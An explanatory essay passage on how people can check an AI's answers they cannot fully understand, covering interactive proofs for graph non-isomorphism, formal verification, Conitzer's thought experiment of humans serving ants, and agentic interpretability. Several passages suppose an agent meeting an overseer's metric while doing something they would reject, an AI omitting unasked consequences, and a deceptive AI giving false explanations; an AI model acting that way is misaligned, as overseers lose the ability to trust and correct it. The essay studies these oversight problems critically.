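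Checking sometimes leads to understanding. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help in formalising a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he was not completely sure of the proof. Within about six months a team led by Johan Commelin had verified the part that worried him most. Scholze said that the work had also taught him why the argument worked. But in this case people worked through the proof to formalise it. If an AI writes both the proof and the code that formalises it, people may learn only that the theorem is true.

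### How to tell that two graphs differ

A checker can also become convinced of a claim without receiving a proof at all. The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Take these two, each with six points and six lines:

first graph: 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6, 6–1

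second graph: 1–2, 2–3, 3–1, 4–5, 5–6, 6–4

The first graph is a hexagon and the second is a pair of triangles, so they differ. Anyone can see this by drawing them, because they are so small. A graph with 100 points can be numbered in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways. If two large graphs are the same, an AI can prove it by showing which point matches which. If they differ, there is no matching to show, and nobody could try every numbering to confirm that none works. Much better methods exist, but nobody has proved that any of them is fast for every pair of graphs.

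In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way round this. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, renumbers its points at random, and shows the AI only the result. Suppose the AI receives

1–4, 1–6, 4–6, 2–3, 2–5, 3–5

and has to say which graph it came from. Points 1, 4 and 6 form a triangle, and so do 2, 3 and 5, so it came from the second graph. If the two original graphs differ, an AI that is good enough at comparing graphs will be right every time.

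If the graphs are really the same, the renumbered version could equally well have come from either. However intelligent the AI is, it can then do no better than guess, and it has an even chance of being right in each round. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1 ÷ 1,048,576

or about one in a million. After another 20 rounds it would be about one in a trillion. The checker needs only a coin, the ability to renumber points, and some way to keep the choice secret.

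At the end, the checker has very good reason to believe that the graphs differ but doesn't know why. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that conversations of this kind exist for every yes-or-no question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. So a weak checker can get reliable answers from a much stronger mind that it doesn't trust.

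But the checker has to know what the claim is. In the example, the claim is that no renumbering turns one graph into the other, and the checker designs each round to test it. Someone with no concept of a graph could follow the instructions by shuffling pairs of numbers, but would not know what the AI had shown by passing. The same is true of Lean, which requires a statement that somebody can read. Both methods could help people greatly with unanswered questions, and with unasked ones once somebody has asked them. If a question depends on a concept people don't yet have, they would have to learn the concept before they could understand what was being checked, which would be impossible if the question is one humans can never understand.

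The secret coin test can still give people a little evidence about a concept they lack. For example, an AI might insist to someone who has never heard of polarised light that two identical-looking lamps are different. The person covers the lamps, secretly tosses a coin to choose one, and lets only that lamp's light reach the AI's sensor. If the AI names the right lamp 20 times in a row, the lamps almost certainly differ somehow, a claim the person could already state without knowing about polarisation. The test doesn't reveal what the difference is, and the AI might be detecting something trivial, such as one lamp being slightly warmer. But it would give people a reason to look further, and a difference to name.

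A proof only shows what follows from its assumptions, so claims about the physical world have to be checked by observation. If an AI's theory used concepts that nobody understood, people could still ask the AI for predictions in familiar terms, such as when a certain star will brighten, and see whether they came true. Correct predictions would be good evidence for the theory in similar cases, but they wouldn't guarantee that it holds elsewhere. Newton's theory of gravity had an excellent record for two centuries but was slightly wrong about Mercury's orbit.

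### Using an answer without understanding it

People have long used things they could not explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not work out how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Taking it in the meantime made sense because patients knew what a headache was and could tell when it had gone. A person can sensibly use an answer without understanding it if they can recognise the result they want and notice any serious harm.

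In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers what happens when even this fails. He expects that a superintelligent AI would have options that do not fit human concepts. He can't give an example, for the same reason that nobody can give an agreed example of a closed question, so he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them. He assumes that the humans obey, and asks what the ants could sensibly have told them to do. The chapter is a series of short memoirs by these imagined humans.

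In one of them, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten the ants. So they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them next to the colonies and spear them, usually before the anteaters have eaten many ants. The ants would be horrified if they understood this, but they can't form the idea of an anteater farm, even after the fact. If they had checked on the humans by counting dead anteaters, the results would have looked very good.

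Restricting what the humans may do prevents the farms but also limits how much they can help the ants. If the humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus destroys the colonies. If they may act only in ways that an ant would recognise, they can steer an infected ant away from the others but can't make an antifungal drug. The ants would have benefited from the drug without understanding it, much as people benefited from aspirin before they knew how it worked. The farms and the drug are equally incomprehensible to an ant, so a rule strict enough to prevent the farms also prevents the drug.

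In the last memoir, the humans may do whatever the ants would want if the ants understood what humans do. After some controversy, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that the ants would probably like to travel close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what the ants would want, because an ant that could understand the offer would no longer be much like an ant.

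### Asking for an explanation

Unlike the ants, people can ask for an explanation and learn from it. A person who found an anteater farm could ask what it was for, and would understand the reply. Someone who could not follow a plan at all could still ask whether it would kill anyone, or what the world would look like in ten years if it went ahead. These questions need no new concepts, and the answers might be enough for the person to reject the plan.

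Conitzer discusses a version of this reply in which language, culture and help from AI keep extending human intelligence, while people's brains stay roughly as they are (Deutsch allows them to add hardware). He finds it fairly plausible, but says that it works only if nothing significant is beyond what humans can learn, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. As evidence against it, he points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. That is weak evidence if Vlerick and Boudry are right that people can have a true theory without grasping it intuitively.

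David Luckham is more pessimistic in *A Future Artificial Intelligence May Attain Concepts Unknown To Mankind*. He argues that all human concepts come from experience of life on Earth, so an AI that explored the universe could form concepts it could never explain to us. But he expects the AI to explore with our telescopes, particle detectors and space probes, which are instruments people can read too. He also says that people explain black holes, which nobody has experienced, in terms of gravity and light. He would need to show why an AI could not explain its discoveries in a similar way.

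Conitzer's demand also seems too strong. To avoid the fate of the ants, people need to learn only enough to notice when a plan would have consequences they care about, not everything. But they might not know which consequences to ask about. If the anteater farm were something humans could understand but would never think of, nobody would ask about it, and an AI that truthfully answered every question might never mention it.

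An AI that volunteers what people need to know would help them understand its answers. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should teach people in conversation, keeping track of what the learner knows and offering explanations before anyone asks. They suggest, for example, that a successor to AlphaZero could find out which ideas a player already grasps, then design puzzles just beyond that player's understanding. The grandmasters had no such help and could not ask AlphaZero why it rejected their moves, so they may have learned less than they could have.

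Kim and colleagues propose this but report no experiment. They also accept that it depends on a cooperative model and may not suit a deceptive one. A deceptive AI could use what it knew about a learner to give a satisfying but false explanation. People could protect themselves by checking the parts of the explanation they could state, but the parts that depended on a concept they had just learned from the AI would be the hardest to check.

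Teaching is also slow. The four world champions spent considerable time on 36 to 48 puzzles each and still missed more than half of the final ones. An AI might produce useful answers far faster than anyone could learn the concepts behind them. People would then have to decide whether to use an answer before anyone understood it, and most patients with a fatal disease would not want to wait for a treatment.
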